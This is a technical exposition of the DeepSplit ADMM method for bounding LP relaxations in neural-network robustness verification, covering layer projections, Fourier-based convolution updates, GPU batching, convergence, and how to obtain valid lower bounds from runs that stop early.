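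The last update adds the current disagreement to each multiplier. If the multipliers start at zero, each one is the running sum of all past disagreements, as Boyd and colleagues point out. If a coordinate of xₖ stays larger than the same coordinate of yₖ for several iterations, that coordinate of λₖ grows, which lowers the target yₖ − λₖ for xₖ and raises the target xₖ + λₖ for yₖ. The gradient of L with respect to λₖ is ρ(xₖ − yₖ), so this update is a gradient step of size 1/ρ. One equation in Chen and colleagues' paper adds the whole gradient to the scaled multipliers, which is correct only for ρ = 1.

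The variables and multipliers take up little memory. The CIFAR-10 network has 380,948 variables and 252,938 multipliers, which fit in 2.5 megabytes in single precision, compared with up to 17 gigabytes for an interior-point method's factor. The projections for linear layers need extra storage, but none needs a matrix that spans more than one layer.

### A network with one neuron

The smallest example is f(x) = ReLU(x) with J(f(x)) = −f(x) and X = [−1, 1]. The minimum is −1, at x = 1. There is only one operation, so p = 1, there are no hidden x variables, and we can drop the subscripts of y, z, λ and μ. The pre-activation bounds are −1 and 1, so S is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose upper side is the line z = (y + 1)/2. The LP minimum is also −1, so the relaxation is exact here.

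With ρ = 1, the updates are

x₀ ← y − λ, clipped to [−1, 1],

x₁ ← z − μ + 1,

(y, z) ← the point of the triangle nearest to (x₀ + λ, x₁ + μ),

λ ← λ + x₀ − y and μ ← μ + x₁ − z.

All the variables and multipliers start at 0. The first two updates give x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1. The point (0, 1) lies above the triangle, and the nearest point of the triangle is (0.2, 0.6), on the upper side. The disagreements are 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and these become the multipliers.

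In the second iteration, x₀ = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and x₁ = 0.6 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.2. The point to project is (0.4 − 0.2, 1.2 + 0.4) = (0.2, 1.6), and its nearest point in the triangle is (0.6, 0.8). Continuing in this way gives the following values:

| Iteration | x₀ | x₁ | y | z | λ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
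| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |

A sixth iteration changes nothing. The run has converged to x₀ = 1 with the value −x₁ = −1, which is the correct minimum.

The value −x₁ is also −1 after the first iteration, but only by coincidence, since x₀ = 0 at that point and the real network returns 0 for this input, not 1. In the second and fourth iterations, −x₁ is −1.2, which is below the minimum. If μ starts at 1 and everything else at 0, the first iteration gives x₁ = 0, which puts −x₁ above the minimum, so the objective value partway through a run is not a valid lower bound.

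In the third iteration all the copies agree and the values are correct, yet x₁ moves away again in the fourth. The update x₁ ← z − μ + 1 leaves x₁ equal to z only if μ = 1, and after three iterations μ is still 0.8. A stopping rule therefore has to check whether y and z are still changing, as well as whether the copies agree. With μ = 1 and the remaining variables at their final values, further iterations change nothing if the other multiplier, λ, is anywhere between −0.5 and 0. This run ends with λ = −0.4.

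The same example shows why the penalty alone isn't enough. If we keep both multipliers at zero and repeat the other updates, x₁ is always z + 1. The pair (y, z) still reaches (1, 1), but x₁ settles at 2, for a value of −2. A larger ρ shrinks the gap between x₁ and z, which is 1/ρ, but never closes it. With multipliers, a fixed ρ is enough, because μ keeps growing until it cancels the effect of J.

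This run reaches the exact solution after five iterations because the solution lies at a corner of the triangle and the projection lands on it. On larger problems, ADMM typically approaches the solution gradually. Boyd and colleagues report that a few tens of iterations often give modest accuracy, but high accuracy can take a very long time.

### Origins of the method

Boyd and colleagues trace ADMM to work by Glowinski and Marrocco and by Gabay and Mercier in the mid-1970s, and trace similar ideas to the mid-1950s. Gabay later showed that ADMM is a special case of Douglas–Rachford splitting, a method from numerical analysis. In this setting, an operator is a map such as the gradient of a function. Minimizing the sum of two convex functions means finding a point where their operators add to zero, and a splitting method handles each operator in a separate step. In DeepSplit, one function contains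 J and the input set X, and the other contains the sets Sₖ.

Researchers had worked out almost all of ADMM's convergence theory by the mid-1990s, well before computers that could exploit the method's parallelism were widely available. General-purpose LP solvers have since moved to GPUs too. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a solver that replaces the simplex and interior-point methods with the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which is related to ADMM. PDLP accepts any linear program, whereas DeepSplit relies on the layer structure of a network.

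Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021) also use the name *DeepSplit*, but for a different, complete verifier based on branch and bound. "Splitting" there means branching on whether a neuron is on or off. They introduced a way to choose which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the relaxations of later neurons. Their verifier doesn't use ADMM, and its reported speedups of one to two orders of magnitude over other complete verifiers don't apply to the algorithm of Chen and colleagues.

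## Closed-form layer updates and how they run on a GPU

Two of the five updates in the DeepSplit loop, averaging the copies and adding up their disagreements, take only a few additions per value. The other three are a projection onto the input set, a proximal step for the objective, and a projection for each layer. For most layers a formula gives the projection exactly, so the loop doesn't need an inner iterative solver. The proximal solver of Bunel and colleagues needs an inner solver because it splits the same problem differently.

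### The input set and the objective

Let x̂ be the image being verified and v = y₀ − λ₀ the point to project. If X is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x̂, the projection clips each pixel vᵢ to [x̂ᵢ − ε, x̂ᵢ + ε]. Pixel values are usually also limited to a range such as [0, 1], in which case the projection clips to the intersection of the two intervals.

If X is an ℓ₂ ball, a point outside it moves straight towards the centre until it reaches the surface:

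x₀ = x̂ + ε(v − x̂)/‖v − x̂‖₂.

When pixel limits also apply, rescaling and then clipping doesn't generally give the nearest point, so the exact projection requires a search over one number, the multiplier of the ball constraint.

An ℓ₁ ball limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes to ε. Projecting a point outside the ball onto it shrinks every change toward zero by the same threshold θ, and sets changes whose absolute value is below θ to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining absolute changes sum to ε. For example, if the changes are (3, 2, 0.5) and ε = 3, then θ = 1 and the result is (2, 1, 0). Sorting the changes by size makes θ easy to find, but Chen and colleagues avoid a full sort by using a selection method whose expected running time is proportional to the number of pixels.

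For a linear J, the proximal step subtracts c/ρ, as in the loop above. For any other convex J, the step still has exactly one solution and involves only the network's outputs. J can't be the smallest margin between the correct class and any wrong class, because that margin is a minimum of linear functions, which is concave. A single run therefore can't replace the nine separate problems for an image.

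### Affine layers

For each layer, write a = xₖ + λₖ and t = xₖ₊₁ + μₖ for the two halves of the point to project. If the layer computes z = Wy + b, its projection minimizes

‖y − a‖² + ‖Wy + b − t‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives

y = (I + WᵀW)⁻¹(a + Wᵀ(t − b)), z = Wy + b.

The inverse always exists, because WᵀW is positive semidefinite and adding I raises all its eigenvalues to at least 1. In the two-neuron network used earlier, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so I + WᵀW is 3I and applying the inverse means dividing by 3. With b = 0, a = (0, 0) and t = (3, 0), the formula gives y = (1, 1) and z = (2, 0). This is a compromise between keeping the input at a and producing the output t, which would require the input (1.5, 1.5).

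The matrix I + WᵀW depends only on the layer's weights, not on the image, the wrong class, the pre-activation bounds or ρ. Its inverse can therefore be computed once and reused in every iteration of every verification problem on the same network, whereas an interior-point method needs a new factorization at every step.

Reusing the inverse also suits GPUs. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* compares GPU and CPU times on 383 problems from a standard test collection. The GPU's advantage in multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector grew with problem size. For the factorization that ADMM solvers for general linear programs often use, the GPU had little or no advantage on average. DeepSplit does its inversions before the loop starts, so the loop contains only multiplications.

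For a layer with many inputs and few outputs, there is a cheaper way to store the inverse. The first fully connected layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 4,096 inputs and 512 outputs, so (I + WᵀW)⁻¹ has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes in single precision. The identity

(I + WᵀW)⁻¹ = I − Wᵀ(I + WWᵀ)⁻¹W

replaces it with a 512 × 512 inverse, which takes up one megabyte, and two multiplications by matrices that are already in memory.

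### Convolutions

A convolution is an affine map, so the same formula applies, but the inverse is impractically large. It is generally dense, even though the convolution's weight matrix is mostly zeros. For the second convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 32,768 inputs, the inverse would have 1.07 billion entries.

Chen and colleagues avoid forming it by using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image of N pixels as a weighted sum of N fixed wave patterns. Shifting one of these waves so that whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite edge multiplies the wave by a complex number. A circular convolution, in which the filter wraps around the edges in this way, is a weighted sum of such shifts. It therefore multiplies the j-th wave by a single complex number dⱼ and doesn't mix different waves.

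In matrix form, with one input channel and one output channel, W = U\*DU. Here U is the Fourier transform, U\* is its inverse, and D is a diagonal matrix with entries dⱼ. It follows that

(I + WᵀW)⁻¹ = U\*(I + D\*D)⁻¹U,

where D\*D is diagonal with entries |dⱼ|². To apply the inverse, transform the image, divide each coefficient by 1 + |dⱼ|², and transform back. The fast Fourier transform takes time proportional to N log N.

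Chen and colleagues print DD where the formula needs D\*D, which matters because the dⱼ are generally complex. For example, a filter that shifts a four-value signal by one place has dⱼ equal to 1, −i, −1 and i. A shift preserves lengths, so WᵀW = I and the correct divisor is 2 at every frequency. Using dⱼ² instead gives divisors of 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the inverse doesn't exist.

Convolutions in neural networks don't wrap around. They usually add a border of zeros, and many evaluate the filter only at every second or fourth position, a spacing known as the stride. With these steps included, WᵀW is no longer diagonal after a Fourier transform. Chen and colleagues therefore split each convolutional layer into three layers, each with its own copies and multipliers:

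1. Padding adds the border of zeros.
2. A circular convolution applies the filters to the padded image.
3. Post-processing crops away the positions where the filter wrapped around, drops those that the stride skips, and adds the bias.

For instance, the first convolution of the CIFAR-10 network pads a 32 × 32 image to 34 × 34. A 3 × 3 filter then fits without wrapping at 32 × 32 positions, and cropping keeps only those. *Convolutional Sparse Coding with Mask Decoupling (ADMM)*, an example from the computational imaging library SCICO, also adds a cropping operator to avoid the boundary artifacts of circular convolution.

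The new layers have simple projections. For padding, WᵀW = I, so y is the average of a and the part of t inside the border, and z is y surrounded by zeros. For post-processing, each kept value of y is the average of its entry in a and the corresponding entry of t − b. Each dropped value equals its entry in a, since the output does not depend on it.

#### Several channels

With n input channels and m output channels, each frequency has a small complex matrix Dⱼ with m rows and n columns, which maps the n input coefficients at that frequency to m output coefficients. The projection transforms all the channels of a and t and then computes, separately at each frequency,

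ŷⱼ = (I + Dⱼ\*Dⱼ)⁻¹(âⱼ + Dⱼ\*t̂ⱼ), ẑⱼ = Dⱼŷⱼ,

where the hats mark Fourier coefficients. (The bias belongs to the post-processing layer.) A final transform turns ŷ and ẑ back into images.

The matrix to invert, I + Dⱼ\*Dⱼ, is n × n, because WᵀW acts on the layer's inputs. Chen and colleagues describe a batch of m × m matrices and give storage proportional to m²N, but m × m is the size of DⱼDⱼ\*, which acts on the outputs. The two sizes are equal only if the layer has the same number of input and output channels. In the first convolution, which has 3 input and 32 output channels, the matrices to invert are 3 × 3.

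Storage is therefore proportional to n²N. For the CIFAR-10 network this gives:

| Layer | Input channels | Padded image | Entries of the dense inverse | Entries in Fourier form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 34 × 34 | 9.4 million | 10,404 |
| Convolution 2 | 32 | 34 × 34 | 1,074 million | 1,183,744 |
| Convolution 3 | 32 | 18 × 18 | 67 million | 331,776 |
| Convolution 4 | 64 | 18 × 18 | 268 million | 1,327,104 |

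The dense inverses would take up 5.7 gigabytes in single precision, while the Fourier versions take up 23 megabytes, even though each complex entry needs twice the space of a real one. Preparation time falls by an even larger factor because inverting a matrix takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of its size. For the second convolution, this is about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations for the dense matrix and 4 × 10⁷ for 1,156 matrices of size 32 × 32. Many networks double the number of channels whenever they halve the height and width of the image. This keeps n²N about the same from layer to layer, so depth alone doesn't make the inverses much bigger.

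In each iteration, the Fourier transforms take time proportional to (n + m)N log N, and the small matrices take (n² + 2nm)N multiplications. (Chen and colleagues give n²mN for the second part, but that is the count for multiplying two of these matrices together, whereas the iteration applies each to a vector in turn.) For the second convolution, the small matrices take 3.6 million complex multiplications, which is of the same order as the 3.9 million nonzero weights in the convolution's matrix. One iteration therefore takes about as much computation as a few runs of the layer itself.

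However, splitting each convolution adds two operations to the chain, so the CIFAR-10 network has 21 operations instead of 13, and J first affects the input image in iteration 22. A large stride also wastes work, because the circular convolution computes every position and post-processing then discards most of them. Chen and colleagues also verify networks that play Atari games from 84 × 84 images. The first layer of these networks has 32 filters and a stride of 4. Its circular convolution produces 225,792 values, and post-processing keeps 12,800 of them.

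### The projection onto the triangle

The update for a ReLU layer needs no matrix, because it projects each neuron's pair of numbers (a, t) separately. For an unstable neuron, it projects the pair onto the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

First check whether the point is already inside. If t ≥ 0, t ≥ a and t ≤ s(a − l), where s = u/(u − l) is the slope of the upper side, the point is its own projection. Otherwise the projection lies on one of the three sides, and we compute the nearest point of each:

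- On the lower side, it is (q, 0), where q is a clipped to [l, 0].
- On the diagonal side, it is (q, q), where q is (a + t)/2 clipped to [0, u].
- On the upper side, it is (q, s(q − l)), where q is (a + st + s²l)/(1 + s²) clipped to [l, u].

The projection is the candidate, of these three, closest to (a, t). Minimizing (q − a)² + (s(q − l) − t)² over q gives the formula for the upper side.

The one-neuron run in the previous section began by projecting (0, 1) onto the triangle for bounds of −1 and 1, where s = ½. The candidates on the two lower sides are (0, 0), at a squared distance of 1, and (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5. On the upper side, q = (0 + 0.5 − 0.25)/1.25 = 0.2 and the height is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The squared distance to (0.2, 0.6) is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, the smallest of the three, so this point is the projection.

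Chen and colleagues' printed rule compares the three candidates but omits the check for interior points. For the same triangle, (0, 0.25) is inside and should not move, but the printed rule moves it to (0.125, 0.125). Without the check, the update projects onto the triangle's outline, which isn't a convex set, so the convergence guarantee for ADMM no longer applies.

Two of the printed candidates also need correcting. The formula for the lower side applies its limits in the wrong order and always returns the corner (l, 0). The formula for the upper side clips q but computes the height from the unclipped value, so the candidate can lie outside the triangle. As a result, the printed rule maps (−0.5, −0.3) to (−0.72, 0.14), but the nearest point is (−0.5, 0). The code used for the experiments may not contain these errors.

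For a stable neuron, the set is a line segment, so one candidate is enough. If l ≥ 0, the candidate is (q, q), where q is (a + t)/2 clipped to [l, u]. If u ≤ 0, it is (q, 0), where q is the value of a clipped to [l, u].

### Other activations, pooling and skip connections

For any other activation function, Chen and colleagues take the region between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on the interval from l to u. They work out the projection only for the ReLU. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, also gives a triangle, and its projection has the same kind of formula. Any activation made of straight pieces gives a polygon, and the rule is again to test whether the point is inside and, if not, compare the sides.

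Smooth activations such as tanh lack a closed form. The smallest convex set around the graph of tanh has a boundary made of curved pieces and straight ones. The nearest point (q, tanh q) on a curved piece satisfies

q − a + (1 − tanh² q)(tanh q − t) = 0,

and no elementary formula solves this equation for q. A numerical method can still do it for all the neurons in parallel, since each equation has one unknown. Alternatively, tangent lines can replace the curve. That restores a closed form, but the polygon is larger than the original set, so the relaxation is looser.

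Pooling layers shrink an image by summarizing small windows of it. Average pooling is affine and needs nothing new. Max pooling returns the largest value in each window. Chen and colleagues name it among the layers their framework covers but give no projection for it, and they replaced the max-pooling layer of one test network with a strided convolution. One option is to solve a small quadratic program for each window. Another is to build the maximum from layers that already have formulas, using

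max(y₁, y₂) = y₂ + ReLU(y₁ − y₂).

This version loosens the relaxation. If both inputs range over [0, 1], the triangle for y₁ − y₂ allows values up to (y₁ + y₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at y₁ = y₂ = 1. The smallest convex set containing the graph of the maximum allows only 1 there. This is an instance of the earlier result on ReLU networks that compute a maximum.

Skip connections add the output of one layer to that of a later layer. ResNet18, the standard image classifier tested with a replaced pooling layer, has several of them. Chen and colleagues write out the updates only for networks that form a single chain, but extending them to skip connections takes just two changes. First, a vector that feeds two later layers gets three copies instead of two, and its update corrects each copy with its multiplier, then averages all three. Second, the addition becomes a layer with two inputs. Let a and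 a′ be the points for the inputs, t the point for the sum, and e = t − a − a′. The projection adds e/3 to each input and subtracts e/3 from t, which makes the sum exact. The variables still fall into two groups, so the convergence theory for ADMM still applies.

### What runs in parallel and what fills the memory

Each iteration can be parallelized at four levels. The neurons of a ReLU layer, or the frequencies of a convolution, can be updated independently, and so can the layers once the x variables are fixed. The work can also run in parallel across the nine problems for an image, which differ only in J, and across images, whose problems also differ in X and in the triangles but use the same weights and cached inverses.

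A GPU runs these updates more efficiently when it solves many problems at once. For a single problem, applying a layer's inverse means multiplying a matrix by one vector, and the GPU spends much of its time reading the matrix from memory. With a thousand problems, it multiplies the matrix by a thousand vectors and uses each entry it reads for all of them. Each problem can have its own ρ, because the projections don't depend on it. The ReLU projection also suits a GPU, which can compute all the candidates for every neuron and then select the right ones, instead of following a different code path for each neuron.

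Tightening the pre-activation bounds one layer at a time also produces natural batches, because the problems for each layer share the same shortened network and differ only in J.

Memory limits the number of problems in a batch. The whole batch shares the cached inverses and transformed filters, which take up about 120 megabytes for the CIFAR-10 network. Each problem also needs its own variables and multipliers. These take up 6.3 megabytes per problem, up from 2.5 without the extra layers for padding and cropping, so a GPU with 16 gigabytes could hold at most about 2,500 problems, or 280 images with nine wrong classes each. The real limit is lower because the GPU also needs memory for the Fourier transforms, the pre-activation bounds (two numbers per hidden neuron for each image), and the previous values of y and z used in a stopping test.

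A batch also runs until its slowest problem finishes, so an easy image takes as long as the slowest one unless the program removes finished problems along the way.

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024) describe other specialized solvers for these relaxations that exploit the structure of convolutions and, like ADMM, run massively parallel on GPUs, again with memory as a trade-off. Unlike these solvers, in each iteration DeepSplit solves the subproblem of every affine and ReLU layer exactly, up to rounding, in a fixed number of operations.

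## Convergence, and when a stopped run gives a valid bound

The DeepSplit loop approaches the LP minimum gradually, so the user has to decide when to stop it. Two residuals indicate how close the run is to a solution. A short calculation with the multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the minimum at any iteration. The current objective value may not be a lower bound, even when the residuals are small, and a verifier that treats it as one can certify a false property.

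### Residuals and tolerances

The primal residual r measures how much the copies disagree, and the dual residual s measures how much they are still moving. If Δ denotes the change in a variable since the previous iteration, then

r² = Σ (‖xₖ − yₖ‖² + ‖xₖ₊₁ − zₖ‖²), summed over k = 0, …, p − 1,

s² = ρ² (‖Δy₀‖² + Σ ‖Δyₖ + Δzₖ₋₁‖² + ‖Δzₚ₋₁‖²), summed over k = 1, …, p − 1.

If r = 0, the variables satisfy every constraint of the relaxed problem. They may still be far from the minimum, because each x update uses the copies from the previous iteration and is out of date once those copies change. If s = 0 as well, the solution is optimal.

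In the earlier one-neuron run with ρ = 1, r and s are first both zero in the fifth iteration. In the third, r is 0 and s is about 0.45. In the fourth, r is 0.2 and s is 0.

Chen and colleagues stop when each residual falls below a tolerance with an absolute and a relative part, a rule they take from Boyd and colleagues. For the primal residual, the tolerance is

√P · ε_abs + ε_rel · M,

where P is the number of consensus equations and M is the norm of the variables they compare. The dual tolerance has the same form, with the number of x variables in place of P and the size of the multipliers in place of M. Chen and colleagues chose the two constants by trial and error. They used ε_abs = 10⁻⁴ and ε_rel = 10⁻³ for the CIFAR-10 network, and values ten times smaller for ResNet18.

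For the 252,938 consensus equations of the CIFAR-10 network, the absolute part of the tolerance alone allows a primal residual of 0.05. Chen and colleagues omit the square roots from their printed residual formulas, although tolerances of this form apply to norms. Unless their code takes the roots, it would compare r² with 0.05 and could stop at r = 0.22.

### Choosing the penalty parameter

A large ρ forces the copies to agree quickly but slows progress on the objective, because the proximal step moves the output by only c/ρ. A small ρ does the opposite. In the one-neuron problem with everything starting at 0, the first iteration gives r ≈ 9.06 and s ≈ 0.14 for ρ = 0.1, and r = 0 and s = 1 for ρ = 10. The run reaches its final values after 3 iterations with ρ = 0.1, 5 with ρ = 1 and 32 with ρ = 10. On other problems, though, a small ρ can leave the copies far apart for a long time.

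Residual balancing adjusts ρ during the run. Chen and colleagues double it when the primal residual exceeds ten times the dual residual and halve it when the dual residual exceeds ten times the primal one. When ρ doubles, the scaled multipliers λ and μ must be halved to keep α = ρλ and β = ρμ unchanged. The usual convergence proof assumes a fixed ρ, so it applies only if the adjustments eventually stop.

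Chen and colleagues tested residual balancing on one MNIST image of a handwritten four. They used their MNIST network with four hidden layers, set ε to 0.02, and minimized the margin of class 4 over class 3. They ran 3,000 iterations with ρ fixed at each of 0.1, 1 and 10, and another 3,000 with residual balancing starting from ρ = 10. Balancing converged much faster than keeping ρ fixed at 10. They report that in their other experiments the starting value of ρ made little difference when balancing was on. This is useful because a user can't know a good ρ in advance, but the detailed comparison covers only one image and one wrong class.

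### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem requires J to be closed, convex and finite at some point, and X and each Sₖ to be closed, convex and nonempty. It also requires a saddle point, meaning a solution together with multipliers that prove it optimal. The LP relaxation has a saddle point whenever it has a solution. Under these assumptions, both residuals tend to zero and J(xₚ) tends to the minimum of the relaxed problem.

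Chen and colleagues cite a convergence rate of O(1/N) from He and Yuan's *On the O(1/N) Convergence Rate of the Douglas–Rachford Alternating Direction Method* (2012). After N iterations the error is at most C/N for some constant C, so one more correct digit can take ten times as many iterations. Subgradient methods have a rate of O(1/√N), so an extra digit can take a hundred times as many.

That guarantee applies to the average of all iterates so far, but DeepSplit returns the last one. A later note, *On non-ergodic convergence rate of Douglas-Rachford alternating direction method of multipliers*, derives the same rate without averaging.

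The constant matters more than the rate. In the standard analysis C is proportional to

ρ · D² + E²/ρ,

where D is the distance from the starting copies to those of a solution, and E is the corresponding distance for the unscaled multipliers. Both are sums over hundreds of thousands of entries for the CIFAR-10 network, and nobody knows them before solving the problem. The theorem therefore can't tell a user how many iterations are enough. Actual runs can be faster than the bound, since first-order methods for linear programs often converge linearly near the solution, reducing the error by a fixed factor per iteration. They can also be slow. *PDLP* (2025) warns that first-order methods may need a number of iterations polynomial in the condition number, which measures how sensitive a problem is to small changes, to reach high accuracy.

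### How a stopped run can certify a false property

Suppose we want to prove that ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.5 for x in [−1, 1]. The claim is false, because ReLU(1) = 1. The specification function is J = 0.5 − ReLU(x), whose minimum is −0.5. This problem differs from the earlier one-neuron problem only by a constant, which doesn't affect the updates.

With ρ = 10, the first iteration gives x₁ = 0.1, so the objective −x₁ of the earlier problem is −0.1, although its minimum is −1. Adding the constant gives J = 0.4, and a verifier that treated this as a lower bound would report the property as proved. J is also positive after the next three iterations, at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The primal residual is zero in all four iterations because the points (0, 0.1) to (0, 0.4) lie in the triangle, so the projection does not move them. The dual residual is 1 each time, so a proper stopping rule would not end the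 run.

A tight tolerance makes such an error small but does not exclude it. Write x\* for the x variables of a solution. Convexity implies that the objective exceeds the relaxed minimum by at most

‖(α, β)‖ · r + ‖x − x\*‖ · s.

This goes to zero with the residuals, but x\* is unknown, so the formula doesn't give a number to subtract from the objective.

The pseudocode of Chen and colleagues returns J(xₚ) as the lower bound, but they acknowledge that this value is not necessarily a lower bound until the algorithm converges. A run that stops at a positive tolerance has not fully converged, so its output is an estimate that may lie slightly above the LP minimum. For a classifier, this error matters only when the minimum is close to zero, so it probably changes certified accuracy very little.

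The risk is greater when DeepSplit also computes the pre-activation bounds, as in the layer-by-layer speed test on MNIST. If a stopped run returns an l above the smallest value a neuron can reach, the triangle built from l excludes some values the neuron can take. The later programs then use an invalid relaxation, and solving them exactly would not correct the error.

### Minimizing with the multipliers held fixed

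To get a valid bound after stopping early, Chen and colleagues suggest holding the multipliers λ and μ fixed and continuing the other updates until they converge. The result is the minimum of the augmented Lagrangian L over x, y and z. This minimum is a valid lower bound for any multipliers, because L equals J wherever the copies agree.

But this inner minimization also has to stop somewhere, and every value of L before the minimum is too high. Take the one-neuron problem with ρ = 1 and both multipliers at zero. After one round of updates, x₀ = 0, x₁ = 1 and (y, z) = (0.2, 0.6), so

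L = −1 + ½(0.2² + 0.4²) = −0.9.

This value is above the true minimum of −1, so it is not a valid lower bound. The inner minimum of −1.5 is a valid but loose bound. The remedy moves the problem from the outer loop to the inner loop and takes extra iterations.

Chen and colleagues similarly criticize the proximal method of Bunel and colleagues, saying that its inner problem must converge before it yields a valid bound. But the method computes the bound from the ordinary Lagrangian, which has no penalty and has a closed-form minimum for ReLU networks.

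### Repairing the multipliers

The same idea works for DeepSplit, although Chen and colleagues don't describe it. Its ordinary Lagrangian, with the terms grouped by variable, is

J(xₚ) + βₚ₋₁ᵀxₚ + α₀ᵀx₀ + Σ (αₖ + βₖ₋₁)ᵀxₖ − Σ (αₖᵀyₖ + βₖᵀzₖ),

where the first sum runs over k = 1, …, p − 1 and the second over k = 0, …, p − 1. By weak duality, its minimum is a lower bound for any multipliers. For most multipliers, however, the minimum is minus infinity, which is valid but useless. We can work out which multipliers avoid this by taking the variables one at a time.

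- **Output.** If J(xₚ) = cᵀxₚ, the terms in xₚ are (c + βₚ₋₁)ᵀxₚ. Nothing else limits xₚ, so the last multiplier has to cancel the objective: βₚ₋₁ = −c.
- **Hidden vectors.** For the same reason, βₖ₋₁ = −αₖ.
- **Affine layers.** Substituting z = Wy + b gives −(αₖ + Wᵀβₖ)ᵀy − βₖᵀb. The minimum is finite only if αₖ = −Wᵀβₖ, and the layer then contributes −βₖᵀb.
- **ReLU layers.** Each neuron's triangle is bounded, so the minimum is finite whatever αₖ and βₖ are. A linear function attains its minimum over a triangle at a corner, so an unstable neuron with multipliers α and β contributes the smallest of −αl, 0 and −(α + β)u. For a stable neuron, we compare the two ends of its segment.

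The input contributes the minimum of α₀ᵀx₀ over X, which for an ℓ∞ ball around x̂ is α₀ᵀx̂ − ε‖α₀‖₁.

After each ADMM iteration, the multipliers already satisfy the condition for affine layers, apart from rounding, because the step from a point to its projection is perpendicular to the layer's graph. The hidden-vector condition fails by

αₖ + βₖ₋₁ = −ρ(Δyₖ + Δzₖ₋₁),

which is minus the corresponding part of the dual residual. A small dual residual therefore means that the multipliers need only a small repair.

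One can repair the multipliers by keeping α = ρλ at the input of every ReLU layer and recomputing the rest. The affine layer before each of these ReLU layers gets β = −α, and the last affine layer gets β = −c. Each affine layer's Wᵀβ becomes the β of the ReLU layer before it. (The three layers that replace a convolution count as one affine layer.) This takes one multiplication by Wᵀ per affine layer, about as much work as one backward pass through the network. The result is the value, at DeepSplit's multipliers, of the dual function of Bunel and colleagues, which has one free multiplier per hidden neuron.

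In the one-neuron problem, the repair sets β = 1 and leaves α free. The bound is

−|α| + min(α, 0, −α − 1).

For α = −0.4 this is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1, the exact minimum. For α = −0.6 it is −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2, which is looser but still valid. In the run with ρ = 10, α is 0 for the first five iterations and −0.4 from then on. The repaired bound is therefore exactly −1 from the first iteration, while the objective at the iterates takes 30 iterations to reach −1.

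In the two-neuron network f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the final affine layer has weights (−1, −1) and bias 2.5, and c = 1. The repair gives β = −1 for that layer, which adds 2.5 to the bound and passes back β = 1 to each ReLU. If both free multipliers are 0, each neuron contributes −2 and the input contributes nothing, for a total of −1.5, the interval bound. If both are −½, the two neurons and the input contribute −1 each, for a total of −0.5, the LP minimum. With −0.4 and −0.6, the bound is −1.1. Any choice of free multipliers gives a valid bound, but an imprecise choice can make it noticeably looser.

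As the run converges, the repaired bound approaches the LP minimum, but it may get worse between iterations, so a verifier should keep the best value so far. It can stop as soon as that value is positive, even if the residuals are still large. Bunel and colleagues show that some multipliers reproduce the bound of Wong and Kolter's fast method. Starting from those multipliers and keeping the best value ensures that the final bound is no worse. Chen and colleagues report no experiment with repaired bounds, so how quickly these bounds tighten on large networks is an open question.

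### Safe bounds in other first-order solvers

Researchers have used similar repairs for other optimization problems. *On the power of linear programming for K-means clustering* (2024) derives a bound for an LP solver that stops early with infeasible multipliers. In its simplest form, the problem is to minimize cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. Multipliers y would give the bound bᵀy if they satisfied Aᵀy ≤ c. If they violate this by a vector r ≥ 0, so that Aᵀy − r ≤ c, then every feasible x satisfies

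cᵀx ≥ bᵀy − rᵀx ≥ bᵀy − rᵀx̄,

where x̄ is an upper limit on x. The violation doesn't invalidate the bound if we subtract its largest possible effect.

A verifier can use this idea without changing DeepSplit's multipliers. Every hidden value of the real network lies within its known bounds, so we can restrict xₖ to those bounds when minimizing the Lagrangian. The term (αₖ + βₖ₋₁)ᵀxₖ then has a finite minimum even if the two multipliers don't cancel. In the first iteration with ρ = 10, both multipliers are zero and x₁ lies between 0 and 1, so the term −x₁ is at least −1 and the bound is again −1.

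Pivi, Liu and Lodi (2026), in *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound*, offer both options, repairing a multiplier or subtracting a penalty for the violation. They prove that the gap between the safe bound and the optimum shrinks at least as fast as the solver's residual. Their problems come from regression, facility location and portfolio selection, not from neural networks, and their solver is a relative of ADMM that avoids solving linear systems. On an instance built from Santander bank data, solving a subproblem to convergence took 263 iterations on average. Stopping once the safe lower bound settled the subproblem reduced this to 118, and adding a safe upper bound reduced it to 17. This suggests that valid bounds can save time as well as make the result sound, although a network verifier's savings could be quite different.

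*Fix and Bound* (2022) points out that for semidefinite relaxations, the dual value from a first-order solver is also a valid bound only at high precision, and uses post-processing to get a safe one. One of its two procedures solves a linear program to find feasible multipliers, and gives no bound if that program is infeasible. The repair for ReLU networks can't fail this way, because every choice of the free multipliers gives a finite bound.

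### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. GPUs usually work in single precision, which rounds each result with a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. The repaired bound adds one term for each of the CIFAR-10 network's 62,464 hidden neurons. Adding these terms one after another can produce an error of up to about 0.004 times the sum of their absolute values. The actual error is usually far smaller, but a positive result in single precision does not by itself prove that the exact bound is positive.

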